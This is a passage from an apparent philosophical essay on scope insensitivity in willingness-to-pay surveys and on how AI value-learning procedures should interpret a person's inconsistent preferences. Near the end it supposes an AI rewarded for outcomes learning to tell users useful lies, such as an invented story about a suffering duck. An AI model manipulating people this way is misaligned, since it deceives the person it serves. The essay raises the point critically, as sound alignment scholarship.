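Signalling needs an audience, so a politician who lays a wreath for the cameras may be signalling, but a widow who lays one alone is not. People filled in the bird survey booklets on their own, so they had almost no audience, although some may have wanted to look generous to the researchers.

A satiable value is one that limited resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. Canadians who would pay for four new national parks but almost nothing for six more seem to have had a value like this. A gesture isn't a quantity that someone can have enough of in this way. The two motives also lead to different payments for very large programmes. If c is 0.004 cents, saving about 2 million birds is worth as much to the household as the gesture, and it would pay about $161 to save that many. A household whose desire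 for rescued birds was already satisfied at 200,000 would still pay about $88 for the same number.

Most real payments are probably mixtures. Someone can believe in the cause, enjoy giving to it and mention it at dinner.

### Can you care about birds and ignore how many die?

A gesture of care for birds seems hollow if the person making it doesn't mind how many of them live. Anderson's account of caring strengthens this objection, because people who value something pay attention to what happens to it. We would doubt the love of a parent who reacted the same way to one injured child as to three. Piper also quotes Anderson's view that it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals and things involved in them. If the payment is supposed to express care for the birds, what happens to them should affect how the person makes it.

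The usual reply is that the gesture is for a cause bigger than the ponds. We can test this reply with Nozick's assumption that an act's symbolic utility can't exceed the utility of what it symbolizes. If the $79.92 stands for an end to deaths in oil ponds, that outcome is worth 8 cents to the household in the 2,000-bird version, so the gesture can't be worth $79.92 unless the household weights symbols about a thousand times as heavily as effects. But if the payment stands for the safety of all 10 million or so waterfowl, that outcome is worth about $400 to the household at 0.004 cents per bird, and an $80 gesture on their behalf is not absurd.

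So the reply succeeds only if the payment stands for something much larger than the programme on offer. The reply is even harder to defend if c is zero, because the household then puts no value on additional birds surviving, and its gesture can't get its value from them. The gesture would have to express something else, such as an objection to the carelessness of oil companies. That objection is reasonable, but we should then stop describing the $80 as what people would pay to save birds.

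### One gesture or a hundred

The value of gestures also depends on how we divide up the acts, as in the partition argument. If a household counts each payment as a new gesture, then under the model it would offer $88 for all the birds at once but $8,000 for the same birds in 100 batches. This seems to count against the claim that $88 was the correct answer.

The defender can say that gestures are supposed to work like this. Sixty one-second silences spread over a day don't add up to a minute's silence. A hundred bouquets sent one at a time to the same friend in hospital would express obsession more than sympathy. Nozick considers a version of his theory in which how much we value an opportunity to express an attitude through an act depends on how recently we last expressed it. On that version, a household that has just paid $80 for ducks has little reason to repeat the gesture the next day.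 It would pay 8 cents for the second group of birds, and nobody could trick it into spending $8,000.

This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it means we can't assume that s stays the same from one situation to another. Nozick says that what an act symbolises can depend on the alternatives. If a household pays to save 2,000 birds when it could save 200,000 for the same price, its payment no longer shows much concern for wildlife, and might even show indifference to the other 198,000. The $79.92 came from people who each saw only one programme. An analyst who uses it to compare two programmes is assuming that the gesture keeps its meaning when people can see both, and the theory gives no reason to expect that.

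An analyst can't add up answers from separate surveys about ducks, seals and wetlands, because each answer may include the same $80 gesture on behalf of nature.

### Whose good is it?

It can also seem self-centred to pay for a gesture. The ducks get nothing from what a payment expresses, and the money could have done more good elsewhere. Adams takes this objection seriously and compares it to the complaint that people who refuse to do something wrong for a good purpose are selfishly keeping their hands clean. He agrees that it would be selfish to always put the meaning of our own lives ahead of the consequences for others.

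But he denies that gestures matter only to those who make them. We care what our friends are for and against, not just how useful they are to us, partly because it affects whether we can be their allies. A patient who gets flowers may cheer up, but only because the flowers show that their friends are on their side. If the patient knew that the friends had sent them to make themselves feel good, the flowers would be much less cheering.

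This reply is convincing for the patient but much less so for the duck, because a duck doesn't care whether anyone in Atlanta is on its side. Other people who love wildlife might care, but they would have to know about the payment. Adams could still say that being for good things is part of living well, even in private. Many people would accept that and still think $80 is a lot to spend on it when 8 cents of the payment is for the birds.

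### An excuse for things that don't work

The most practical worry is that people can use symbolic value to excuse failure. A government can defend a useless policy by saying that it sends a message. Nozick says one sign that people are acting for symbolic reasons is that they carry on despite strong evidence that the act doesn't have its intended effect, and sometimes refuse to look at the evidence. He suggests that some measures against drugs may survive because they symbolise reducing drug use, and that minimum wage laws may symbolise helping the poor.

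Nozick recommends that reformers replace a harmful policy with one that expresses the same concern and does less damage, because simply abolishing it takes away something that people value. Adams sets a stricter condition, arguing that a gesture can lose its value if its likely results would do too much damage to the thing it is meant to support. He also warns that symbols must not replace the good we are able to do, and cites the biblical prophets who condemned worship by people who showed no concern for justice.

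In the case of the birds, these conditions remove much of the conflict between the two readings. If two programmes cost the same and express the same concern, their symbolic value is equal, so we should choose the one that saves more birds. The model gives the same result, since the large programme is worth $8 more. The conflict remains when the better symbol does less good. Nozick mentions the choice between spending money to rescue a trapped miner and spending it to prevent accidents. Prevention might save more lives, but many people think that leaving a known person to die underground would express something terrible about a society. Nozick does not think we must always put doing more good ahead of symbolic value in such cases. Someone who values each life equally will find it hard to agree, and I know of no argument in this literature that should change their mind.

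### Wreaths and nets

The expressive reading is most convincing when more money or effort can't do more good. Nobody can help the dead named on a war memorial, so a town that lays one wreath for 500 of them has not failed any of them. A person who refuses to salute is rejecting the whole regime, and doesn't need to do more when the regime has more victims. A parliament that declares torture wrong can use the same words however many prisoners there are. Each of these gestures also has an established form, so other people know what it means.

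The bird survey has almost none of these features. Asking the most a household would pay for wire netting sounds like asking about a purchase. Paying the higher prices that would fund the netting is also a poor way to express anything, since people who dislike ducks would have to pay them too. The shoppers only wrote a number on a form, which cost them nothing. A shopper might have written $80 to express sincere concern for wildlife without being prepared to pay $80.

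It would have been clearer to ask separately whether the government should make oil companies cover their ponds and how much the netting is worth to your household. People who object to the ponds on principle could reasonably support requiring the nets whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds were dying, but it is harder to see why they should put the same price on the netting in both cases.

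## Can evidence separate a mistake from an expressive value?

Suppose a shopper would have written $80 on the bird survey regardless of how many birds their booklet mentioned. They may value every bird equally and have failed to take in the number. Or they may have wanted to make a gesture for wildlife, in which case $80 is what they meant to write. Both kinds of shopper give the same answer, so we can't learn how many of each there are by collecting more forms.

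### Four households with the same answer

AI researchers have the same problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function is how much the person values each possible outcome. The planner is whatever turns those values into actions, including biases and lapses of attention. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

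Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, because for any reward function there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. The four households below would all offer $80 whether a programme saved 2,000 birds or 200,000.

| What the household wants | How it arrives at $80 | What would serve it best, if every option cost the same |
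|---|---|---|
| To save birds, at 4 cents each | Overlooks the number and answers as if it were always 2,000 | The programme for 200,000 birds |
| To make one gesture for wildlife | Correctly | Either programme |
| Nothing | Writes $80 out of habit | It makes no difference |
| To kill birds, at 4 cents each | Gets its own goal backwards, and also overlooks the number | Leaving the ponds uncovered |

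Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify dismissing the last two households, though most of us would. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. The program for the household that wants to kill birds is hardly longer than the program for the one that wants to save them, because it only adds two reversals that cancel out. The program for the household that wants nothing is among the shortest. Sensible explanations tend to be more complex, since they have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

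Defenders of the $80 can't argue that their explanation is better just because it doesn't need a theory of errors. The same argument would support taking the expressive reading to an absurd extreme, where people always want to do exactly what they do and never make mistakes.

Watching people for longer doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict what the person would do in every situation, including any experiment a psychologist could run. To get from behaviour to values we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption is that people's answers are closer to their values when they have the relevant facts in front of them. People evidently share many assumptions like this, since they often agree about who is being irrational. But this one isn't neutral between the two readings,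 because they differ on whether the number of birds is relevant.

Passing a scope test wouldn't settle the matter. In *The scope test revisited*, Banerjee and Murphy (2005) find that sensitivity to quantity is neither necessary nor sufficient for consistent preferences.

### Five tests

With some normative assumptions in place, we can look for situations in which the two readings predict different behaviour.

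| Test | If the flat answer is a mistake | If it expresses a value |
|---|---|---|
| People see all the quantities side by side | Offers rise steeply with the number | Offers stay close together |
| They learn that someone else will save the birds anyway | They stop paying | They may still pay |
| They learn that their payment will achieve nothing | They stop paying | They may still pay |
| They pay by tax instead of by anonymous gift | They offer the same for the same birds | The offer may change, because a tax may express less |
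| They see their own inconsistency and can revise | They change their answers | They stand by their answers |

The predictions for a mistake assume that the person wants to save birds and values each one equally. The expressive reading is harder to refute because its predictions are vaguer. What a gesture means depends on the circumstances, so standing up for the birds may seem pointless once somebody else has covered the ponds, or it may still seem worth doing.

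Only the side-by-side comparison and the chance to revise directly test whether the number of birds matters to people. The other tests show whether people are paying for results at all, but someone can care a great deal about results and still overlook the number.

### Seeing the numbers together

Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one quantity alone, from joint evaluation, in which they judge several side by side. *When is more better* (2005) names separate evaluation as one cause of insensitivity to magnitude, along with reliance on feeling and quantities that are hard to judge on their own. All three probably affected the bird survey.

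In Kahneman and Ritov's experiment on animals in a coastal preserve, each person judged several sizes of decline. A steeper decline raised offers by about as much for unpopular species as for popular ones. This additive pattern is weak evidence of symbolic value. It would fit a gesture plus a separate payment for the loss, but Kahneman and colleagues report the same pattern when people judge painful experiences, where nobody is making a gesture. People seem to reason that a medical procedure is "quite painful, but it is short", treating its length as one more feature. Adding features together is apparently a common way to judge things when a quantity is hard to ignore.

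In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich report that people who rely on feeling respond to whether there is any of something but hardly to how much, while people who calculate respond more steadily to the amount. FORRT's online record of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, with a mixed outcome. It used music books and cash rather than pandas. As in the original, the value of what people received mattered less when it came as music books than as cash, but the effect accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 per cent in the original.

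Even a large effect would fit both a mistake and an expressive value. We would expect someone who pictures a single bird to put a high value on saving any birds at all but hardly more on saving many, and we would expect the same from someone who pays mainly to make a gesture. Calculating makes people more sensitive to quantity, but asking them to calculate also suggests to them that quantity matters.

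### Asking about one before asking about all

Fundraisers can make donors compare quantities without showing them a list. *Unit Asking* (Hsee and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method in which donors first say what they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, then decide what to give for the whole group. This greatly increased donations for the group, including in real fundraisers. The researchers attribute this to donors ignoring the number of people at first and then trying to make their donation consistent with it. Someone who would have given $20 for a group of children might also name $20 for one child, and then feel that the whole group deserves more.

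Later work casts doubt on the apparent explanation that people are correcting a mistake. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), Maier and colleagues tested a version in which the number of people to be helped rises step by step until it reaches the full group. Across four donation studies with 2,045 participants, they found no evidence that people would give more for larger groups. Asking about smaller numbers first gave donations a single boost that did not depend on group size. If donors had noticed that they were undervaluing the other members of the group, a bigger group should have produced a bigger correction.

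A fifth study, with 537 participants, used contingent valuation instead of donations. This time people responded to the number, whichever way the researchers asked. One explanation is that people use different standards for a gift and for the value of an outcome, so the same person could give $20 to a fund of any size and still think that helping more people is worth more. If so, it would be wrong to treat a flat donation as a measure of what the outcome is worth to the donor. But this doesn't explain the bird survey, which also used contingent valuation and still got flat answers.

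### If somebody else will pay

When other people's contributions lead someone to give less, economists say those contributions crowd out the gift. The size of this effect helps show whether people care about what a charity achieves or about their own act of giving.

In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) matched each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had burned down. The student could donate money for books, which the American Red Cross would give to the child. A foundation had already promised a fixed amount, and the students knew that nobody else would buy the child any books. Each student made six decisions with different amounts of money, and the researchers carried out one of them, chosen at random.

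In one comparison, the students had either $46 while the foundation gave $4, or $40 while the foundation gave $10. A student who cares only about the child's books should give exactly $6 less in the second case. The students gave 97 cents less for each dollar moved to the foundation, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34 instead, they gave 82 cents less per dollar. Students with $40 also gave less when the foundation gave more, whereas someone making a fixed gesture would have given the same amount.

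Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then estimated each student's motives. Thirty-seven cared only about what the child received, 33 cared about both that and giving it themselves, and eight cared only about their own giving. The other seven mostly gave all or nothing every time, which made their motives impossible to estimate. Across the group, the act of giving accounted for only about 3 per cent of the weight students placed on generosity. In *Mixed Feelings*, Konow also rules out warm glow as the only motive for giving.

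This is good evidence that people often give to achieve something, but the finding may not apply to larger causes. Each student was one of only two donors to one child. By the researchers' formula, a typical student with $40 would give about $23 if the foundation gave $4, and about $15 if it gave $28. If other donors had already given $1 million, the student would give about $2, almost entirely for the sake of giving, and another million from others would make no visible difference. That extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows how, when a cause is large, someone who cares mostly about results could look like someone making a gesture. Flat donations to a big wildlife fund are therefore poor evidence of what donors value.

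The logic doesn't apply to anyone who understood the bird survey correctly. The survey asked what the whole programme was worth to a household, so the answer should have included the value of all the birds. The logic would apply to shoppers who thought they were contributing to a fund.

### Paying for nothing, and paying by tax

The cleanest way to test whether people give for the results is to have them make gifts that change nothing. Crumpler and Grossman did this in their warm-glow experiment. Each of the 144 students chose a charity from a list of ten, and the experimenter's contribution fell by whatever the student gave, so the charity's total stayed the same. Students in the later sessions took a short quiz meant to make this clear. The average gift was still 20 per cent of the student's money. In comparable experiments where gifts do help the charity, people give between 30 and 50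 per cent, so perhaps half of ordinary giving would continue even if it didn't help the charity.

Some of these students may have wanted to save the experimenter money, or guessed that the experimenter hoped they would give. We also can't tell from the result whether students gave as a gesture or for a warm glow, because both come from the act of giving.

Crumpler and Grossman also describe an experiment on taxes by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005). Some participants had $18 to divide and their chosen charity started with $2, while others had $15 and their charity started with $5. When the researchers explained that everyone had begun with $20 and paid a tax to the charity, the $15 group gave about $3 less than the $18 group. When the researchers didn't mention a tax, the $15 group gave no less. Someone who cared only about the charity's total would have given less in both cases.

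People apparently count a tax as their own contribution if they know they have paid it. This weakens one objection to the expressive reading of the bird survey, that higher petrol prices are a poor way to stand up for wildlife. Shoppers who knew what the higher prices were for might have seen paying them as their own contribution.

Oddly, the people in this experiment ignored their charity's starting amount unless they heard about a tax, while the Pittsburgh students responded to the foundation's gift almost dollar for dollar. One possible reason is that an extra $3 makes less difference to a large charity than to one child. Another is that each Pittsburgh student saw the foundation's gift change between decisions, while people in the tax experiment made only one decision. If the second reason is right, separate evaluation can make people look indifferent to results as well as to numbers.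 Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues say there is limited evidence that asking the same person several times affects average choices, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Does comparing reveal a value or create one?

Someone who sees 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds on the same page can guess that the researcher expects different answers, and may offer a few dollars more for the larger number to avoid looking foolish. Critics of joint evaluation therefore argue that it pressures people to answer consistently and doesn't reveal what they valued beforehand.

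Comparison can change people's judgments. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors about damage to coral reefs and about a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among elderly people. Visitors who considered the reefs first expected more satisfaction from helping (an average rating of 3.54) than those who considered the cancer first (2.84). The order reversed when people judged each problem after seeing the other, with 4.18 for the cancer and 3.24 for the reefs. Seeing both problems presumably made people ask whether human health should come first, a question that didn't arise when they saw only one. We can call the second answers more considered, but it is hard to say that people already held those views before they compared the problems.

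Comparing two rescues of the same kind of bird introduces fewer new considerations, because both programmes use the same nets and only the number of birds differs. But this makes the number seem like the point of the question, so a shopper who had been thinking about careless oil companies may stop thinking about them.

*The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that people don't automatically favour a larger number after seeing a smaller one. In three studies with 3,442 participants, people imagined working for an aid organisation and judged projects to treat a disease spread by contaminated water. In the first study, some participants judged a project that would help one person in one village, then a project that would help four people in another. They were less motivated to support the second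 project than people who hadn't judged a smaller one first. Asking about one person increased support only when that person belonged to the larger group. However, the instructions told people to judge each project independently, which may have discouraged them from comparing the villages.

When people see all the quantities, they feel pressure to be consistent, so if their offers rise, we can't tell how much of the rise is due to that pressure. Offers that stay flat despite the pressure are better evidence that people don't think the number should affect what they pay. The donors in Maier and colleagues' studies made such offers, although they may simply have had a fixed sum in mind for charity.

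Leaving time between the questions can reduce the pressure. Heberlein and colleagues interviewed 617 Wisconsin property owners by telephone twice, about two weeks apart, and asked about the smaller good in one interview and the larger in the other. Fewer than half offered more for all the local lakes than for four of them. But respondents could not easily compare their answers, so we don't know what they would have said if they had considered both together.

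Hsee and Zhang (2004) give a different reason to distrust joint evaluation. They argued that people often compare options when they choose but then experience only the one they chose, according to Anvari, Olsen and colleagues in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. A person might take a dull job for $70,000 over an interesting one for $60,000 because the difference in pay looks important side by side, and then hardly notice the extra money. This objection is good if a payment is meant to make the payer feel better. It is much weaker for the birds, because the extra 198,000 benefit from being alive whether or not the payer notices the difference.

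### Inviting people to change their minds

Asking people whether they stand by their answers seems more direct than watching what they pay next. Follow-up interviews in the Wisconsin study showed that the respondent who offered less for 800 wolves than for 300 had a reason, though the answer would look like a mistake to anyone who assumed more wolves must be better. Heberlein and colleagues also measured how much people liked and thought about the smaller and larger versions of each good, because someone who cares more about a local lake than about the whole region may reasonably offer more for the lake.

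Revision is less reliable when someone else supplies the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's work on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't simply rely on people's judgments of their own rationality, because these depend on their past experience and on how someone presents the issue. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

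The same could happen with the birds. A shopper might raise their offer after hearing that a hundred small programmes would add up to $8,000, then lower it after hearing that nobody is obliged to make a hundred gestures for one cause. If the last argument always wins, the revised offer depends more on the order of the arguments than on what the shopper values.

A better test would show the shoppers all three programmes and their original answer, present the arguments for both readings in random order, and ask again a few weeks later. It would also ask separately how much good each programme does and how much the household should pay. If someone still offered $80 for any number of birds and could explain why, it would be hard to call that answer a mistake. The original $80 would be hard to defend as an expression of someone's values if they said they had overlooked the number of birds and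 gave the same revised answer whichever argument came first.

The experiments on crowding out and unit asking described here did not involve ducks in oil ponds, but they suggest that most people care about what their money achieves, which counts against treating the whole $80 as a gesture. They also suggest that people rarely have a price per bird in mind, even when they can compare quantities. I suspect most shoppers who saw all three programmes would offer more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, but far less than a hundred times as much. This pattern could mean that they value both the gesture and the birds, that each additional bird matters less to them, or that they have only partly corrected a mistake.

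## Which reading should an idealization procedure adopt?

An idealization procedure has to produce an answer even for people who never had a price per bird in mind. Suppose Ellen, an imaginary shopper in the bird survey, would write $80 if her booklet mentioned 2,000 birds and $88 if it mentioned 200,000. If she saw both programmes side by side, she would write $20 for the small one and $150 for the large one. An AI must choose between them for her, and they cost $5 and $60, as in the earlier example. The better choice depends on whether the AI uses her separate answers or her side-by-side ones.

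| | 2,000 birds for $5 | 200,000 birds for $60 | Better deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | $80 − $5 = $75 | $88 − $60 = $28 | Small programme |
| Side-by-side answers | $20 − $5 = $15 | $150 − $60 = $90 | Large programme |

The AI could correct only Ellen's facts, or also make her consistent, or work out what she would want after unlimited reflection.

### Correcting her facts

The mildest procedure corrects false beliefs and changes nothing else. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a version for gambles by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer people's beliefs about the odds from their bets. Kőszegi and Rabin then work out what those people would have chosen if they had known the real odds.

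This helps Ellen little, because her booklet already gave the number of birds. If she took "much less than 1 percent" to mean half a percent, the AI can correct that. Otherwise it returns her original answers.

But perhaps she read the number without grasping it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. Many people would say that Denny is missing something, even though he has all the facts.

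It is less clear what vividly imagining 200,000 birds would involve. If Ellen pictured each bird for ten seconds, the small programme would take her five and a half hours and the large one would take 23 days without sleep. By the end, she might care a hundred times as much about the large programme as the small one, or feel nothing. Carlsmith asks why a procedure should include vivid imagination, or give more weight to calm reflection than to emotional reflection, since no fact about the world settles this.

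A stricter test would count a failure to grasp the number as ignorance only if it leads to wrong answers to factual questions. Ellen might not know whether 200,000 is most of the country's ducks or a small fraction, and the AI could tell her. If she gets such questions right and still writes $88, she isn't ignorant of anything about the birds.

She did not know that a programme a hundred times larger or smaller was possible. That is a reason to think her side-by-side answers are better informed, though the comparison may also have created the difference between those answers.

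### Making her consistent

Suppose Ellen would pay $80 for each of 100 groups of ponds in turn, but only $88 for all of them together. A procedure that requires consistency has to change at least one of these answers, but it can do so in several ways.

| Consistent valuation | First 2,000 birds | All 200,000 birds | What Ellen gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value per bird, at the higher price | $80 | $8,000 | Her $88 answer |
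| Equal value per bird, at the lower price | $0.88 | $88 | Her $80 answer |
| Square-root curve | $80 | $800 | Her $88 answer, and $80 for each later group |
| One gesture plus a small price per bird | $80 | $88 | $80 for each later group |

*The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) explains why requiring consistency doesn't determine which of these options to choose. Someone deciding between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the countryside might keep changing their mind. It may be rational for them to settle on one, especially if an estate agent charges a fee for every switch, but their existing desires may not determine which one. If they don't, an economist who assumes a precise preference and works out the person's welfare from it has added a preference the person didn't have.

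The statistician Leonard Savage ran into this problem with his own theory of rational choice. In the Allais paradox, he preferred the safe gamble in one pair and the risky gamble in the other, a combination his theory ruled out. He redescribed all four gambles as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets, and decided that his choice in the second pair had been a mistake. Thoma points out that people in this position can also become consistent by changing their choice in the first pair.

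Thoma is concerned with people's own interests and sets aside altruistic choices because they don't track what is good for the chooser. Ellen's payment is at least partly altruistic, so we can't use Thoma's argument to say what would make her better off, but the same gap exists in what she values.

### Throwing out the bad answers

The AI could discard the answers Ellen gave in error instead of repairing all of her answers. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method for this. As Infante and colleagues explain it, the method separates the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't count. The analyst accepts a preference between two options if it holds under all such conditions, and leaves the options unranked if it changes with the conditions.

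Suppose we treat seeing the other programme as an ancillary condition. Ellen would pay $50 for the small programme if it were the only one described, but not if she saw both. So the method implies only that the small programme is worth between $20 and $80 to her, and the large one between $88 and $150. Both are worth their cost, but the AI can't tell which is the better deal.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing the range by deleting suspect choices, which people made when something impaired their attention or ability to process information. If Ellen skimmed past the number in her booklet, we should delete her separate answers, and the remaining answers favour the large programme. If seeing both programmes pressured her into inventing a difference, we might delete her side-by-side answers, and the remaining ones favour the small programme. The result depends on what counts as an impairment,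 and the two readings disagree about that.

Many behavioural economists want to go further and recover a complete set of preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ask what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They object that it treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, though nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

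Their evidence includes an experiment in which students priced a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 for students who owned the mug and were asked to sell it, but $3.12 for those choosing between a mug and money. It seems irrational for the price to depend on whether the student owns the mug, but the difference doesn't show which price is wrong.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks whichever dessert is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much nicer the cake is. If that knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall, he can take the one at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. A perfected Ellen could likewise know everything about each duck and still have to decide whether her payment is a purchase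 or a gesture.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Ellen makes a similar mistake if she wants to save as many ducks as possible but picks the small programme when the large one costs the same. The AI can correct this mistake without discovering a hidden price per bird.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. He appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. This defense avoids the doubtful psychology, but Thoma's objection still applies, because attitudes can fit together in more than one way. Thoma exempts Bernheim and Rangel from the objection because their method can leave options unranked. Their method is therefore less useful when a decision can't wait, but more faithful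 to people like Ellen.

### Does explaining an answer discredit it?

Suppose a psychologist shows Ellen that she wrote $80 because she pictured one oily duck. She may feel that the explanation undermines her answer. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the idea with a belief about trees. You believe that baobabs are native to Australia, then discover that you took a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. According to these arguments, our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without tracking moral truth.

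If the picture of the duck would have led Ellen to answer about $80 whatever the number of ducks, her answer is no evidence about whether the number matters. Adjusting her answer to scale linearly with the number needs a separate argument, such as the claim that each duck's death is equally bad.

The preference for multiplying has causes too. Ellen learned at school to multiply the price of one item by the number of items, and she may apply that rule to ducks out of habit. Anyone who discredits her feelings because of where they came from has to explain why this habit is more trustworthy. Dale and Saad point out that the most ambitious debunking arguments also undermine our judgments about which values should replace the old ones.

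It also matters whether there is a moral truth that Ellen could get wrong. If there is, a process that ignores the number may lead her away from it. But some philosophers think that moral facts depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette, which nobody can debunk by showing that different attitudes would have produced different rules. If moral facts are like this, the question is whether Ellen would reject her answer once she knew what produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she was trying to impress a friend.

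The psychologist's explanation therefore counts most against people who thought they were responding to the number. If Ellen says she offered $88 because 200,000 is a lot of birds, and then learns that she would have offered $80 for 2,000, her reason has failed. If she says she was standing up for wildlife, the duck she imagined may simply be what moved her to do it. She could still have made up that reason afterwards, so the AI should ask her to reconsider rather than replace her answer without asking.

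*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes attributing human errors partly to situations unlike those in which our moral intuitions evolved. A choice about 200,000 distant birds is clearly such a situation. But the essay also describes those intuitions as only an approximate, partial ranking of outcomes, which many different sets of precise values would fit. Valuing every bird equally and valuing a gesture plus a small amount per bird both rank the large rescue above the small one, so this theory of errors gives no reason to prefer either.

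### Reflecting for as long as it takes

More demanding procedures let people change their values as well as their beliefs. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant information, without anyone praising, blaming or pressuring them. Brandt called the desires that survive rational. He expected some desires to fade, including those that come from generalising from untypical examples. A single oily duck isn't untypical of ducks in oil ponds, so it is hard to say whether Ellen's desire to pay $80 would fade.

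Ideal-adviser theories are instead based on what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. Ellen's adviser might value every bird equally and still tell her to give $80 to whichever programme she likes, because she would soon give up on anything more demanding. Coherent extrapolated volition adds more idealization and applies it to everyone.

Carlsmith's main worry about such theories is that they give us no way to pick the right idealization without relying on the values that idealization is supposed to produce. We can identify an ideal judge of the time because there is a correct time. But if Ellen's values are whatever she would hold after ideal reflection, we have no independent standard for deciding which reflection was ideal.

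The order of experiences may also matter. Suppose Ellen spends a month washing oiled ducks and then hears that a hundred small programmes save as many as one large one. She might conclude that each duck deserves the same. Suppose instead that she first joins a campaign against careless oil companies and comes to see her payments as a way of taking sides. When she later washes the ducks, the work reminds her what the campaign is for. She ends up with the same information in either case, but in the first she values birds in proportion to their number, while in the second she wants to make a gesture.

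Both Ellens probably approve of their own histories, so we can't use that approval to choose between them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but reliably turns altruists into egoists. You might call it brainwashing beforehand, but after reading it you would think it had shown you the truth. Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter either, because even if ten copies of you think about each step for a thousand years, you can still wonder whether a hundred would have found a mistake.

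Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that idealization produces too many ideal selves to give a definite answer. They may still agree on some things. Carlsmith notes that almost none of your plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. We would also expect almost all of Ellen's ideal selves to choose the large programme if it cost the same as the small one, but they would disagree about whether it is worth an extra $55. Yudkowsky proposes an AI that acts where people's idealized wishes agree. Such an AI could choose the large programme for Ellen if the costs were equal, but it could not decide for her whether to pay the extra $55.

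Carlsmith concludes that our ideal selves are better thought of as advisers than as authorities, and that we partly create ourselves by deciding what to value. If so, an AI that simulates Ellen's reflection and acts on the result may have made a choice that was hers to make.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some AI researchers think it is a mistake to start from preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI should learn a person's preferences and satisfy them as far as possible. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way of trading one value against another.

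Their criticism of how AI systems learn preferences matters directly for Ellen. A common model assumes that people choose better options more often, with some random noise. For a choice between paying and refusing, it gives:

P(refuse) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × (v − p)))

Here v is what the programme is worth to her, p is the price, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose Ellen sees only the large programme and refuses to pay $100 for it. With β at 0.01 per dollar, the chance of this is about 53 per cent if the programme is worth $88 to her, but less than one in a trillion trillion if it is worth $8,000. We would therefore infer from the model that 200,000 birds are worth something like $88 to her. This inference treats her flat answers as an accurate guide to what she values, because the model allows for random slips but not for a systematic failure to consider the number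 of birds.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes current methods for treating preferences as static and the same for everyone. But Ellen's answers change as soon as she sees a second programme. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the coherent extrapolated volition framing as not very useful.

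Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that negotiators with bad values may agree on bad standards. They want AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would leave legitimate disagreements about values open. On their view, an AI must tell Ellen truthfully how many birds each programme saves, but it seems the AI should let her decide whether she should care about the number.

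The honesty requirement also limits how an AI may influence Ellen. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system rewarded only for good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. A system rewarded for saving more birds might tell her a made-up story about one suffering duck.

### Five policies

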